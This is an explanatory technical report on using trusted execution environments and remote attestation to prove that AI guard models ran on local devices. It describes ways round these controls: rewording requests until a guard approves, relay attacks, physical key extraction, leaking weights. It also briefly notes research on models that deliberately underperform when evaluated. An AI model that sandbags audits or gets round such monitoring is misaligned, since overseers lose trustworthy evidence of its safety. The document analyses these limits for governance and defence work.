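The system could hide part of this delay. The guard has to approve the prompt before the assistant processes it, and TZ-LLM's method could load the assistant's first layers during those 2 seconds. A 0.44-gigabyte guard could also stay in secure memory permanently, since it would take up less than 3% of the board's total memory. The delay from checking the reply is harder to hide, because the guard can't finish the check until the assistant has finished generating the reply.

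## What does remote attestation prove, and what does it leave unproven?

A guard model inside protected hardware reassures outsiders only if they can tell that it ran. The school that allows homework help from a filtered assistant can't inspect the family's laptop, so it has to rely on signed evidence. That evidence can establish quite precisely which program checked a given reply. But the school cares more about whether the reply was acceptable and whether the son used another assistant, and the evidence is much weaker on both points.

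### The roles and one exchange

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has published a common vocabulary for attestation in *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues). The document distinguishes the party that checks the evidence from the party that acts on the result.

| Role | Task | On the family laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The laptop, through its TEE |
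| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that measures and signs | The processor's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the measurements of known good software | The publisher of the runtime |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those values and issues a result | An attestation service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The school |

The school could check the evidence itself, since one organisation can hold several roles. If it uses a separate service, the evidence can reach that service by two routes. In the "background-check model", the laptop sends its evidence to the school, which forwards it to the service. In the "passport model", the laptop sends its evidence directly to the service, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to the school. The passport model probably suits a family better, because the school doesn't see the laptop's technical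 details. The laptop can also reuse the result, although the result is older each time.

Suppose the laptop had a TEE large enough for the whole assistant. Call the program inside it *f*, and let it contain the inference engine, the guard model and the school's policy. The exchange below combines the challenge that Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*, describe for Intel SGX with a method for signing individual replies from Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*:

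1. The TEE loads *f*, and the hardware computes the measurement *m* = Hash(*f*).
2. The verifier sends a *nonce* *n*, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The son enters a request *x*. The assistant writes a reply *r*, and the guard model checks it.
4. If *r* passes, *f* computes a commitment *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and gives *d* and *n* to the hardware.
5. The hardware signs *m*, *d* and *n* together with a key that never leaves it.
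6. The verifier receives *x*, *r* and the signed evidence. It follows the certificates from the signing key back to the manufacturer, compares *m* with the published value, recomputes *d*, and checks that *n* is the number it sent.

If someone changes a letter of the reply, *d* no longer matches. If someone removes the call to the guard model, *m* no longer matches.

When every check succeeds, the verifier knows that a genuine chip had loaded *f*, and that *f* submitted *d* for signing after the verifier sent *n*. The chip would sign any value that *f* gave it, so the signature alone does not prove that the guard model approved *r*. That conclusion also depends on *f* requesting a signature only after the guard's approval, which somebody has to confirm by reading the source code of *f*.

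The conclusion rests on several assumptions:

- The signing key has stayed inside the chip. An owner who extracts it can sign whatever she likes.
- The chip measures *f* correctly and keeps other software out of the TEE.
- The published measurement belongs to the source code that somebody read.
- Nothing inside the TEE can obtain a signature without the guard's approval.
- The hash function and the signature scheme are secure.

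The cryptography is probably the safest part of remote attestation. *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (2025) proves, for a formal model of the protocol, that forging evidence is no easier than forging the digital signature it relies on. Attackers are more likely to succeed against the hardware, the program or the way the verifier interprets the result.

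The nonce shows only that the chip signed the evidence after the verifier sent the number. The chip may have measured *f* days earlier, when the assistant started, and the son could switch the assistant off a second after the signature. Birkholz and colleagues treat this gap as unavoidable and let each verifier decide how old a result it will accept. Signed timestamps are an alternative to nonces, but many TEEs have no trusted clock of their own.

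To check *d*, the school needs to see the son's request as well as the reply, which reduces his privacy. The program could instead compute *d* from the reply alone, but then the evidence wouldn't show which request the reply answered. Somebody could take a correct answer about one medicine, such as "Yes, that dose is safe", and present it with valid evidence as an answer about another.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

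Jin and colleagues built a working version of this proof for online agents. They were concerned about developers who falsely claim to run a safety filter (a *guardrail*). A developer could publish the whole agent to show that the claim is true, but its prompts may be a trade secret. In their design, *f* therefore contains only the guardrail and a wrapper, both open source. The hardware measures *f*, which then loads the private agent and passes all its inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail.

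They tested the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers people on messaging services. The agent ran in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for cloud servers, and used GPT-5.1 as its model. Telegram users could ask the agent for proof of a reply. This demonstration leaves the request out of *d*, so it has the weakness described above. The published protocol also doesn't mention a nonce from the verifier, although it creates new evidence for each request.

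The researchers simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the evidence in 100 and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time. The trials confirm that the software performs its checks, but they don't test whether the enclave resists an attack. The design relies on Amazon's assurance that it does.

They also measured speed with two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which classifies unsafe content, and Loki, which looks up a reply's factual claims on the web.

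| Task | In the enclave | Without it | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing a reply (safety test) | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing a reply (fact test) | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34%, which matches the mean of the two safety-test rows. The mean of all four rows is about 30%. Producing the evidence took about another 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5, a delay that people chatting with a bot would hardly notice.

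The cost rose much more. The server with the enclave costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small server that could otherwise run OpenClaw. It has to be larger because an enclave holds a Linux kernel and all the guardrail's software in memory. On a laptop that a family already owns, the same requirement would leave less memory for other programs.

The speed figures don't apply to a laptop running the models itself, because the enclave contained no AI model and called GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard over the internet. The evidence therefore shows that *f* called a service that offers Llama Guard, but the user has to trust the service to run the right weights. Running a guard model locally inside the TEE would remove the need for this trust, since the measurement could cover the model's weights too, but the laptop would have to do all the guard model's computation.

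Llama Guard's accuracy limits the value of the proof. Its precision on unsafe content was 0.59 and its recall 0.54, so 41% of its alarms were false and it missed 46 of every 100 unsafe items. Each of those 46 could carry a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. Because the code has to be public, a dishonest developer can also test different wordings on a private copy of the guardrail until one gets past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers and attaches genuine evidence to every message.

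### When the prover owns the device

In this experiment, the developer is the prover, the user is the verifier, and Amazon has the machine. On the family laptop, the prover is the mother or her son, who also has the machine. Jin and colleagues could trust Amazon to measure the code and protect the keys, but the school has to trust a chip in the prover's house. Birkholz and colleagues state that in many cases, such as with mobile phones, the owner must not be able to extract or modify the attestation keys.

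The owner also chooses what to prove. A Telegram user asks for evidence about a reply they already have, whereas the school receives only the conversations the family chooses to send. The son could ask for a complete essay in several different wordings, keep the reply that gets past the guard, and send the school evidence of a harmless chat about commas. If the attempts were independent, a guard with a recall of 0.54 would miss at least one of five about 95% of the time (1 − 0.54⁵). Real attempts aren't independent, but the son can make more than five.

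Attestation can prove that a filtered conversation happened, but not that every conversation was filtered. The son could run another model in Ollama on the same laptop, and the TEE's evidence about *f* would be exactly the same. What Birkholz and colleagues call layered attestation can cover more of the machine. The laptop's read-only start-up code measures the next program to load, which measures the operating system, which could in turn measure each application. If that operating system refuses to start unapproved programs, the evidence could rule out a second model on the laptop. The family's computer would then be locked down, but the son could still use an unfiltered model on his phone.

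Attestation is more useful to an outsider who controls something the owner wants. RFC 9334 gives the example of a healthcare system that refuses to send medical records to a device in an unknown state. A clinic could likewise send patient files only to AI assistants in an attested runtime with a privacy filter. A doctor could still run a different model, but the clinic's server wouldn't send it the files. The key-release scheme for encrypted weights works on the same principle. RFC 9334 lists that use too, with the customer as a possible attacker.

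### What the measurement leaves out

A measurement identifies a program but does not assess its quality. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), an introduction to AMD's server TEE, describes this as "identity, not behavior". If the runtime's publisher builds in a backdoor, or the policy makes the guard model approve everything, the chip will measure and sign that version just as reliably.

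The measurement may not cover the policy. Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs in SGX enclaves, lets a developer mark a file as "trusted", which includes its hash in the enclave's measurement, or as "allowed", which gives the program access to the file without checking its contents. If the policy file is only "allowed", the owner can empty it without changing *m*. A reviewer would have to check how the files are marked as well as the code.

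Proof-of-Guardrail leaves the agent out of the measurement to keep it private. This is risky because an agent that can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, or send its own text to the component that requests signatures. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts from the developer and no executable code, but this would exclude some useful agents.

*AgenTEE* (2026) instead proposes putting the agent, the inference engine and third-party components in separate virtual machines on an edge device, each with its own attestation, and controlling the channels between them. A misbehaving agent would then run outside the guardrail's memory. The measured overhead was under 5.15% compared with ordinary processes. The design needs Arm CCA, so it isn't yet an option on ordinary phones.

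### Attacks after loading

The measurement also stays the same if an attacker takes over *f* while it runs. *GuaranTEE* (Morbitzer, Kopf and Zieris, 2022) gives the example of a program that fetches private data if a user's input matches a stored password, and public data otherwise. If the code for public data has a bug that lets an attacker overwrite the address where the program continues, the attacker can make the program jump to the code that fetches private data without entering the password. The program's code hasn't changed, so its launch measurement is still correct.

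*Control-flow attestation* aims to detect such jumps. It records the order in which a program's blocks of code run and compares this with a map of permitted paths. In the example, the map has no path from the public branch to the private one, so the verifier can tell that something went wrong and where. Morbitzer and colleagues run the program in one enclave and the comparison in another, so an attacker who takes over the program can't alter the result.

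The method depends on a complete map of the program's legitimate paths. Analysing the code misses jumps that the program calculates as it runs. Running the program many times reveals those jumps, but some legitimate paths may never appear. The researchers therefore recommend the method for small, single-function services, such as one that signs vaccination certificates. A short rule checker for tool calls might qualify, but a full inference engine would be much harder to map. Their prototype also added considerable overhead when the processor was busy.

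*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) traces execution on both the main processor and the GPU, where most of a language model's arithmetic happens. Earlier systems of this kind didn't cover the GPU. Because a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, WarpGuard records one path for each group of 32 threads that move in step, and separate paths only where the group splits. It also checks that the main processor starts the right GPU program at the right moment. Without this check, an attacker could make a robot replace its obstacle detector with another approved model that nearly always reports a clear path, and each processor's record would look normal. The system ran with moderate overhead on a small NVIDIA Jetson board.

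Neither system would help much against the son. Lindenmeier and colleagues assume that the operating system and GPU drivers can be trusted, but a laptop's owner controls both. More importantly, a jailbreak needs no illegal jump. When a cleverly worded request gets the guard model to approve an essay, the engine runs the same code as for any other request, only on different numbers. Control-flow attestation protects the code around the model but doesn't make the model's decisions more reliable.

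### Evidence from the wrong machine

Evidence can pass every check and still come from another computer. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a relay attack in which a malicious application forwards the verifier's challenge to a different machine that runs the expected software. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) considers a similar attack by someone who controls a server and wants to hide its location. A nonce doesn't prevent the relay, because the other machine signs it immediately. At home, the son could forward the school's challenge to a friend's laptop and keep using his own without a filter.

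The relay is harmless if the school only wants to know that a certain reply passed the guard model, because the reply did pass, on the friend's laptop. But the school can't use the relayed proof to establish that the son's laptop has a filter.

A relay is also dangerous when the outsider sends a secret. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a user who connects to an attacker's machine, which reads each request and passes it on to the genuine service. The user doesn't notice because the answers are right. The usual defence is to include the TEE's public key in the evidence, as in the key-release scheme. This ties the evidence to the connection, so that a machine in the middle can't read the messages. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls designs weak if they bind only a nonce to the evidence, and robust if they bind data specific to the session,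 such as the server's certificate.

This binding shows that the connection ends in a genuine TEE, but not who owns the machine. *TEE Anchor* adds proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation where physical attacks are infeasible. This works for data centres but would exclude nearly every household. The school could instead register the laptop's own key at the start of the year and accept only that key, but the key would then be a permanent identifier that lets the school recognise the laptop everywhere.

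### Updates and attested properties

Any change to *f* produces a new measurement, even a spelling correction in the policy. Until the publisher lists the new value, the school's verifier will reject the device of a family that has updated promptly. The verifier also has to drop the values of flawed old versions, as a provider does when it releases keys. If one hash covers everything, five approved engines, four guard models and ten policies require 200 reference values, compared with 19 if each component is measured separately.

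*Property attestation* relieves the verifier of some of this work. The verifier asks whether a system has a certain property, and a trusted authority lists the measurements that qualify. The school could ask for "an approved homework filter" and leave the list to an education authority, but it would still depend on that authority's judgement.

A TEE can also compute a property itself. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs a computation in an SGX enclave, which then signs the result together with hashes of the inputs. The enclave can, for example, test a model and certify its accuracy on a particular dataset, or certify that a particular model produced a given output from a given input. The paper assumes that the prover controls the whole computer except the TEE, which is close to a device owner's position. Properties that can't be computed, such as where a dataset came from,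 need a certificate from an outside party.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) extends the approach to large language models, using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Training data is often too large for protected memory, so the software reads records from an ordinary disk in random order. A normal hash would depend on that order, so the system uses a *multiset hash*, which gives the same value for the same records in any order and lets the TEE update the hash as it reads each record. The system can attest to training, fine-tuning, quantization and chat sessions. Common operations took less than 11% longer.

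For local models, attested quantization seems the most useful of these. A 4-bit copy has a different hash from the original, so a verifier that has only the original's hash can't recognise it. A signed record that the copy was made from the original would let the verifier link the two. Attested fine-tuning can show which dataset was used, but not whether the model still refuses what it used to refuse. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks and side channels, so their results apply more directly to a guarded server than to a machine at home.

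### Attestable audits

The verifier may care more about how a model behaves than about its origin. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, have a TEE run an auditor's safety tests. The model's provider doesn't have to show its weights to the auditor, and the auditor doesn't have to show the tests to the provider, who might otherwise train the model to pass them. The process has three steps:

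1. The provider can have a TEE quantize the model and sign a statement that links the two versions.
2. The provider and the auditor send the encrypted model and tests to a TEE. It runs the tests and publishes a signed result in a public log, with hashes of the model, the test code and the data.
3. When someone later uses the model, another TEE checks that its hash matches the audited one. It signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result.

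Their prototype ran a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three tests. It answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit version on a GPU. In a toxicity test, it gave toxic replies to 2.4% of prompts, compared with 2.6% on the GPU. The enclave generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU, and cost 2.2 times as much per token as an ordinary processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the ordinary processor. By the published prices, the enclave costs nearly 50 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a protected GPU to reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

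Each version needs only one audit, so a company could run the audit on a server and the laptop could just check the hash. It would be sensible to audit the guard model too, because the school would then have evidence that a filter ran and a trustworthy figure for how often that exact filter fails. A recall of 0.54 would at least be public. The score still applies only to the auditor's tests, and Schnabl and colleagues mention research on models that deliberately underperform when evaluated.

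### How close this is to ordinary use

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models while they run. It classes TEE attestation as "near-term", meaning that the technology exists but would take roughly two to three years to integrate or scale up. It also assesses each method against twelve kinds of adversary (four roles at three levels of capability). TEE attestation is rated adequate against two, partly adequate against six and inadequate against one, and the other three don't apply.

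These ratings are for major commercial providers that serve models from data centres. Ansari names local models as a limit on what the ratings cover and doesn't rate them separately, so "near-term" is not a forecast for laptops and phones, which have further to go. Ménétrey and colleagues point out that Arm TrustZone has no built-in remote attestation. Researchers have designed protocols that add it, but these need the manufacturer to provide a secret in the hardware and a secure start-up process.

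The table shows how the guarantees apply to the family laptop, assuming that the signing key has stayed in the chip, the chip works as its manufacturer describes, and the cryptography is sound.

| Claim | Status | Why, or on what condition |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine chip loaded the program with measurement *m* | Proven | The signature covers *m* |
| That program submitted this request and this reply for signing | Proven | The signature covers *d* |
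| The chip signed after the school's challenge | Proven | The signature covers the nonce |
| The guard model approved this reply | Proven under assumptions | The program requests a signature only after approval, and no attacker or unmeasured agent has bypassed it |
| A particular model wrote the reply | Proven under assumptions | The program checks the weights' hash and includes it in the evidence |
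| That model achieved a certain safety score | Proven under assumptions | The audit ran in a TEE, and the auditor's tests are sound |
| The evidence comes from the family's own laptop | Proven under assumptions | The school registered the laptop's key beforehand |
| No other model ran on the laptop | Proven under assumptions | The evidence covers the operating system, which blocks all unapproved programs |
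| The filter is still on | Not proven | The owner can switch it off after the signature |
| The policy is a good one and the reply is safe | Not proven | A measurement identifies the policy and the guard model but doesn't evaluate them |
| The son had no help from a model on another device | Not proven | The evidence covers one machine |

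## Do the guarantees hold when the device's owner is the attacker?

Remote attestation and key release depend on the chip's signing key staying inside the chip. In a data centre, guards, cameras and other staff help to keep it there. A device owner who wants to escape an imposed policy can work on the chip in private for as long as she likes. If she fails, she loses at most a laptop, and the provider never finds out.

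The other two arrangements are less exposed to attack. The mother has no reason to attack a policy she set herself. Her son might want to forge the school's evidence, but few families would risk a laptop and hundreds of dollars over homework. With an imposed policy, by contrast, one person's successful attack can free everyone else from the policy too.

### What the chipmakers promise

Chipmakers acknowledge that their TEEs don't fully protect against a device owner who attacks them. In a technical paper on the memory protection behind SGX and TDX, Intel (2026) rates the secrecy of protected memory under physical attack as "partial". Intel claims no protection in the standard mode against a physical attacker who alters that memory. A stronger mode offers some protection, but neither mode prevents replay, in which an attacker restores old memory contents.

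AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Both companies' chips do encrypt memory, and *Proof of Cloud* says this protects against simpler physical attacks, such as reading the memory chips after switching the machine off.

ARM (2009), in its white paper on TrustZone, divided attacks by the equipment they need. "Hack attacks" use only software, "shack attacks" use cheap electronics from a high-street shop, and "lab attacks" use tools such as electron microscopes. Designers can use TrustZone to build defences against many hack and shack attacks, but lab attacks are outside its scope. Yiu (2023) writes in *What can software developers do about side-channel and fault injection attacks?* that TrustZone "is not designed to handle physical attacks". Wang, Shi and colleagues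 exclude physical attacks on TZ-LLM because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory.

Excluding physical attacks is easier to defend for servers than for household devices. Trusted Firmware-A's *Generic Threat Model*, which covers the reference firmware for Arm processors, treats attacks that need physical access as unlikely on servers but more common on internet-connected devices. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects the exclusion even for servers because he thinks physical access is exactly what enclaves should protect against. Cloud customers have some reason to agree with him if they bought TEEs to avoid having to trust the operator.

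### Three attacks on servers

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three physical attacks:

- **WireTap** required physical access to an Intel server and under $1,000 of equipment, and it let researchers extract an SGX signing key and forge evidence that Intel's verification software accepted, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.
- **Battering RAM** required access to a server's motherboard and a device that cost less than 50 euros, and it exposed protected data on both Intel and AMD servers, as KU Leuven announced.
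- **TEE.fail** also required physical access and under $1,000, and it compromised signing keys on newer servers, so that Schneier counts the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA as defeated.

Intel replied that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its protection and that it wouldn't issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommended its stronger memory mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel did not change its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD planned no mitigations for TEE.fail, nor for Battering RAM, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025).

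The affected servers will probably stay vulnerable for as long as they run, because a software update can't replace the memory-encryption hardware. In October 2025, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. Intel's technical paper, revised in April 2026, still listed the same limits.

None of these attacks shows that a particular phone or laptop can be broken into. Phones usually have their memory soldered in place or stacked on the processor, which makes it harder to reach, but most also lack the memory encryption that the researchers had to defeat. Phones also have a weak security record. ARM noted in 2009 that people could use a USB cable and a desktop program to bypass the lock tying many handsets to one network. In 2019, a researcher published a flaw in the start-up code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. Because that code is read-only, Apple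 can't fix the phones it has already sold, although the flaw didn't by itself expose the keys in the Secure Enclave.

The price of the equipment for these attacks matters more here than the techniques. The equipment costs less than many laptops, so a designer can no longer assume that defeating a current server chip takes a laboratory. The skill to develop such an attack is still rare.

### One break may be enough

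The case against imposed policies is a short argument:

1. Among the many owners of a device, somebody will break one.
2. One break yields either the weights or a signing key that can obtain them.
3. Anyone can copy the weights without limit.
4. The policy therefore soon binds only the people who never tried to escape it.

Large numbers make the first premise plausible. If each of *N* owners has an independent chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

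1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If a million owners each have a one in 100,000 chance of breaking the protections, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%. This calculation overstates the risk because it treats the owners' chances as independent. They all face the same design, and if it is sound enough, they may all fail. Most owners will never try, so the risk depends on whether the few best attackers can succeed.

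In its white paper, ARM assumes that an attacker with enough time and money can break any security, and recommends that designers state their goal as the minimum number of days and dollars an attack should require. Criminals won't spend more on an attack than they expect to earn from it, but a model that cost millions to train is worth far more than $1,000 of equipment. This economic limit applies less to academics and hobbyists, who attack devices for prestige or fun. An attacker also may not need to break the hardware, since ARM notes that bribing someone with access to design information is usually cheaper and faster than reverse engineering a chip.

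The second premise follows from how key release works. An attacker who can read the protected memory can take the decrypted weights. An attacker with a signing key can make an ordinary program look like an approved TEE, and the provider's server will then send that program the key to the weights. A lesser flaw might only let the owner skip the monitor on her own laptop, so every other owner would have to repeat the attack. ARM calls an easily repeated attack on a whole generation of devices a *class-break*. The first attack may require expensive research, but afterwards an unskilled owner can follow published instructions.

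The third premise is the hardest to dispute. The 8-bit Llama-3-8B that Wang, Shi and colleagues tested fits on a cheap memory stick. The provider can ask websites to remove stolen copies, but it can't delete copies on private disks. Larger models need more expensive hardware to run, so fewer people can use the stolen weights, but this doesn't limit how many people can keep them.

### Separate keys, revocation and renewal

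To limit the damage from a lab attack, ARM mainly recommends giving every device its own secret. An attacker who takes apart one device then learns only the secret of a device she already owns. This works well when the secret itself needs protecting, as with a bank card. But every laptop runs the same model, so extracting the weights from one laptop is enough to steal it. ARM makes the same point about media players, where protecting the key does little for a film's owner if people can steal the decrypted film.

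Separate keys do make *revocation* possible, in which the provider stops accepting evidence signed by a stolen key. But the provider first has to find out about the theft. It will probably notice if the attacker posts the signing key online or sells forged evidence to many customers, but if she uses the key only once, to obtain the weights, her request looks like one from an ordinary laptop.

Revocation also comes too late for weights that somebody has already extracted, because the stolen copy works without the server. It protects the next model, but the provider may have to reject every device with the same flaw. If the flaw is in the hardware, this cuts off all the innocent owners of that processor. Intel's servers can create a new identity through a factory reset, which invalidates endorsements of the old one. A reset deals with an identity that leaked earlier, but it doesn't stop an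 owner who still has the machine from attacking it again.

Requiring devices to renew a key online, for example every month, has similar limits. The provider can refuse a revoked device and look for one identity making requests from several places, so a stolen signing key is useful for less time. But an attacker needs only one successful request to obtain the weights.

### Marked copies

The provider could instead try to make leaking the weights risky by changing them slightly for each customer, so that a copy found online identifies the customer it came from. This *watermarking* doesn't directly undermine any of the premises, but it might deter someone who could break the device from sharing the weights. OML 1.0's secret questions could serve as watermarks if each customer's copy gave different answers to them.

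The provider would have to add the marks before encrypting the file. If every customer downloaded the same encrypted file and the TEE added the mark after decryption, an attacker with a stolen signing key could decrypt the file in an ordinary program and get an unmarked copy. The provider therefore has to prepare a different file for each device. It could limit the extra work by marking only a small part of the weights and sharing the rest across devices.

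The mark also has to survive quantization and fine-tuning, which change many of the weights. Two customers can compare their copies and remove or blur the differences. Even a perfect mark identifies only the registered buyer, who may have used a false name or sold the laptop. Marked copies could deter a hospital employee with a career to lose, but probably not an anonymous criminal, and they do nothing to contain a leak once it has happened.

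### Stronger memory encryption

Better hardware would weaken the first premise, and stronger forms of memory encryption already exist. According to a passage quoted in the comments on Schneier's post, early versions of SGX used a stronger form but encrypted no more than 256 megabytes. Server TEEs may have to protect terabytes, and the stronger encryption would slow them down severely.

Protecting memory is easier on a laptop than on a server, because an 8-gigabyte model needs far less than a terabyte of protected memory, though still about 30 times what early SGX offered. However, slower memory access would slow every token the model generates. Intel suggests that software can make some attacks harder by adding random data to what it stores, which uses extra memory. TEE.fail also recommends software countermeasures, but The Hacker News reports that these are likely to be expensive.

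Even if memory were well encrypted, the owner could still attack the processor itself. Smartcards resist such attacks much better because their makers design the whole chip to do so. In ARM's 2009 account, the manufacturing methods behind this resistance also limited smartcards to about 5–20 megahertz and very little memory, so they could protect a key but not run a model. Yiu explains that physical protection usually takes up chip area, uses more power and can reduce performance, and that many chip vendors won't pay for it because their customers don't need it. If a policy were meant to restrict a laptop's owner, she would have to pay for hardware that protects the device against her own attacks.

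### The record of films and game consoles

Film studios and console makers have spent decades trying to control devices that their customers own. ARM says the most widely published class-breaks are attacks on DVDs and games consoles.

DVDs used an encryption system called CSS, with keys built into every licensed player. In 1999, programmers published DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs. Because the encryption was so weak, people soon worked out other players' keys, and revoking a few would have achieved little.

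The designers of AACS, the copy protection system for Blu-ray discs, included a way to revoke keys from the start. When attackers extracted keys from player programs for PCs, the licensing body revoked them in 2007, and users had to update their software to play new discs. Revocation worked as designed, but it couldn't protect discs already on sale, and attackers had a new key within weeks. HDCP, which encrypts video on its way to a screen, failed more completely in 2010, when someone published its master key. Anyone with that key could create keys for new devices, so revoking individual devices no longer helped.

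Consoles have a better record. The Xbox One, released in 2013, lasted roughly a decade without a break that allowed widespread piracy. Its designers took physical attacks by the owner seriously. Microsoft also let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack the console. Other consoles did worse. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the Nintendo Switch's read-only start-up code. Nintendo couldn't fix the consoles it had already sold, but it corrected later ones and banned modified consoles from its online services.

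The Xbox One is good evidence that the first premise doesn't always hold. A company that designs the processor, operating system and software together, and accepts the cost, can keep owners out for years. But the film industry's experience is a better guide to what would happen after a break. Breaking one console doesn't unlock the others, because each owner still has to modify her own machine, and the maker can punish her by taking away online play. Extracted weights are more like a decrypted film, which plays on any machine and needs nothing from the studio.

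### What a delay is worth

Delaying attackers is useful even if the protection eventually fails. Game publishers accept temporary protection because many of their sales come soon after release. A model's provider could reason the same way if it expects to replace the model within a year. Developers of other software could use the delay to fix the bugs that the model would help attackers find.

A protection that would hold off any single attacker for years can fail much sooner when many people attack it. If *n* groups work independently, and each would need *T* years on average with an equal chance of success at any moment, the first success comes after *T*/*n* years on average. For twenty groups that would each need ten years, that is six months. If the groups share what they learn, the time is shorter still.

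How much the delay helps also depends on whom the policy is meant to stop. Before the first break, the son has almost no chance of removing the monitor that keeps the assistant from harassing his classmate. Afterwards, he only needs to download a stolen copy and run it with an ordinary inference engine. Many users would still keep the locked version because it came with the laptop, works well and gets updates. Some would avoid stolen copies for fear of malware, and ARM warns that device owners who download tools to break protections often infect their own machines.

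A policy that reduces casual misuse could therefore keep much of its value after a leak, but one meant to deny ransomware help to organised criminals would lose most of its value at once, because they have the motive to find the stolen weights and the skill to run them. If a similar open model exists, they don't even need the stolen weights.

### Why Proof of Cloud doesn't work at home

Cloud customers can reduce the risk from physical attacks by accepting evidence only from machines in a known data centre. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call the general idea Proof of Cloud. They argue that customers already rely on the data centre's operator not to attack the hardware, and that a verifier should at least be able to check who that operator is.

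The design in *Proof of Cloud* combines evidence from the TEE with evidence from a TPM certified by the cloud provider. Their measurements overlap, so the verifier can check that both describe the same machine. An attacker who runs the TEE in a basement and borrows TPM evidence from a data centre would produce measurements that don't match.

Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsement, is simpler. When a provider installs a server, the server creates an identifier, and the provider signs a statement that the identifier belongs to a machine in its inventory. The TEE's evidence includes the identifier, so a verifier can check it against the signed statement. Google Cloud has a public registry that serves a similar purpose for its own machines. Flashbots, which develops software for cryptocurrency networks, uses the registry to check whether evidence comes from a Google data centre.

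All these methods depend on the provider's records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that if an insider removes a server from the building, the server can continue to produce valid evidence until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its inventory. Many cloud customers can tolerate this risk because a large provider would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain from attacking one customer's server.

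When the owner of a family laptop is the attacker, the person looking after the hardware is also the one attacking it. Proof that the laptop is in the family's home wouldn't give the provider any reason to trust the hardware. The manufacturer can certify that it made the laptop, but not that nobody has opened it since. The provider could require the model to run in a data centre, but then it would no longer be local.

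A hospital is an intermediate case. It has a locked server room, named administrators and a licence to lose, so a provider might reasonably trust what it says about its hardware and bind it by contract. The WireTap researchers similarly advised networks that rely on SGX to require further permission before trusting a new participant, instead of admitting anyone with valid evidence. A provider that followed this rule could still serve the hospital but hardly any households.

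## Could a device refuse to run models that have not been approved?

Once a readable copy of a model's weights is public, nobody can enforce a policy on its use by withholding the decryption key. Enforcing one then requires controlling the machines that could run the model.

*Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) describes a demonstration system, built by the institute and the start-up Mithril Security, for leasing a secret model to a customer who runs it on their own server. An Intel SGX enclave hides the weights, measures how much the customer uses the model, and contains an off-switch that the customer can't remove. If the same weights were public on Hugging Face, the customer could avoid these controls by running that copy.

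Gomes draws a similar lesson from export controls. They work reasonably well on physical goods that officials can trace, but in the 1990s the US failed to restrict the export of strong encryption because people could copy the code. Open weights are just as easy to copy, whereas GPUs are physical goods.

### Safety certificates for models

A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that a GPU refuse to load a model's *tensors* (the blocks of numbers that hold its weights) unless the model has a safety certificate. An obvious way to build this is for an authority to sign the hash of each approved model. The device then hashes each model before loading it and checks for a matching signature.

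The post compares this scheme to the certificates that browsers check when opening a secure website. But a website certificate proves much less than a safety certificate would have to. The issuer usually checks only that the applicant controls the site's address, so fraudulent shops can get certificates too. The post acknowledges that nobody knows how to reliably establish that a model is safe, and suggests certifying instead that a model is the developer's original version.

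A hash can establish that a model is the original version, but the original isn't necessarily safe. The local models that wrote Sokhansanj's false election post were unmodified, so they would all have qualified for a certificate.

One proposal would put the approval check in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. New GPUs need recent versions of CUDA, so their owners couldn't keep using an older version that lacks the check. However, much of CUDA runs on the main processor, where an administrator can alter it. The administrator could also avoid CUDA by using Vulkan, a graphics interface that llama.cpp supports, or by running a small model on the main processor.

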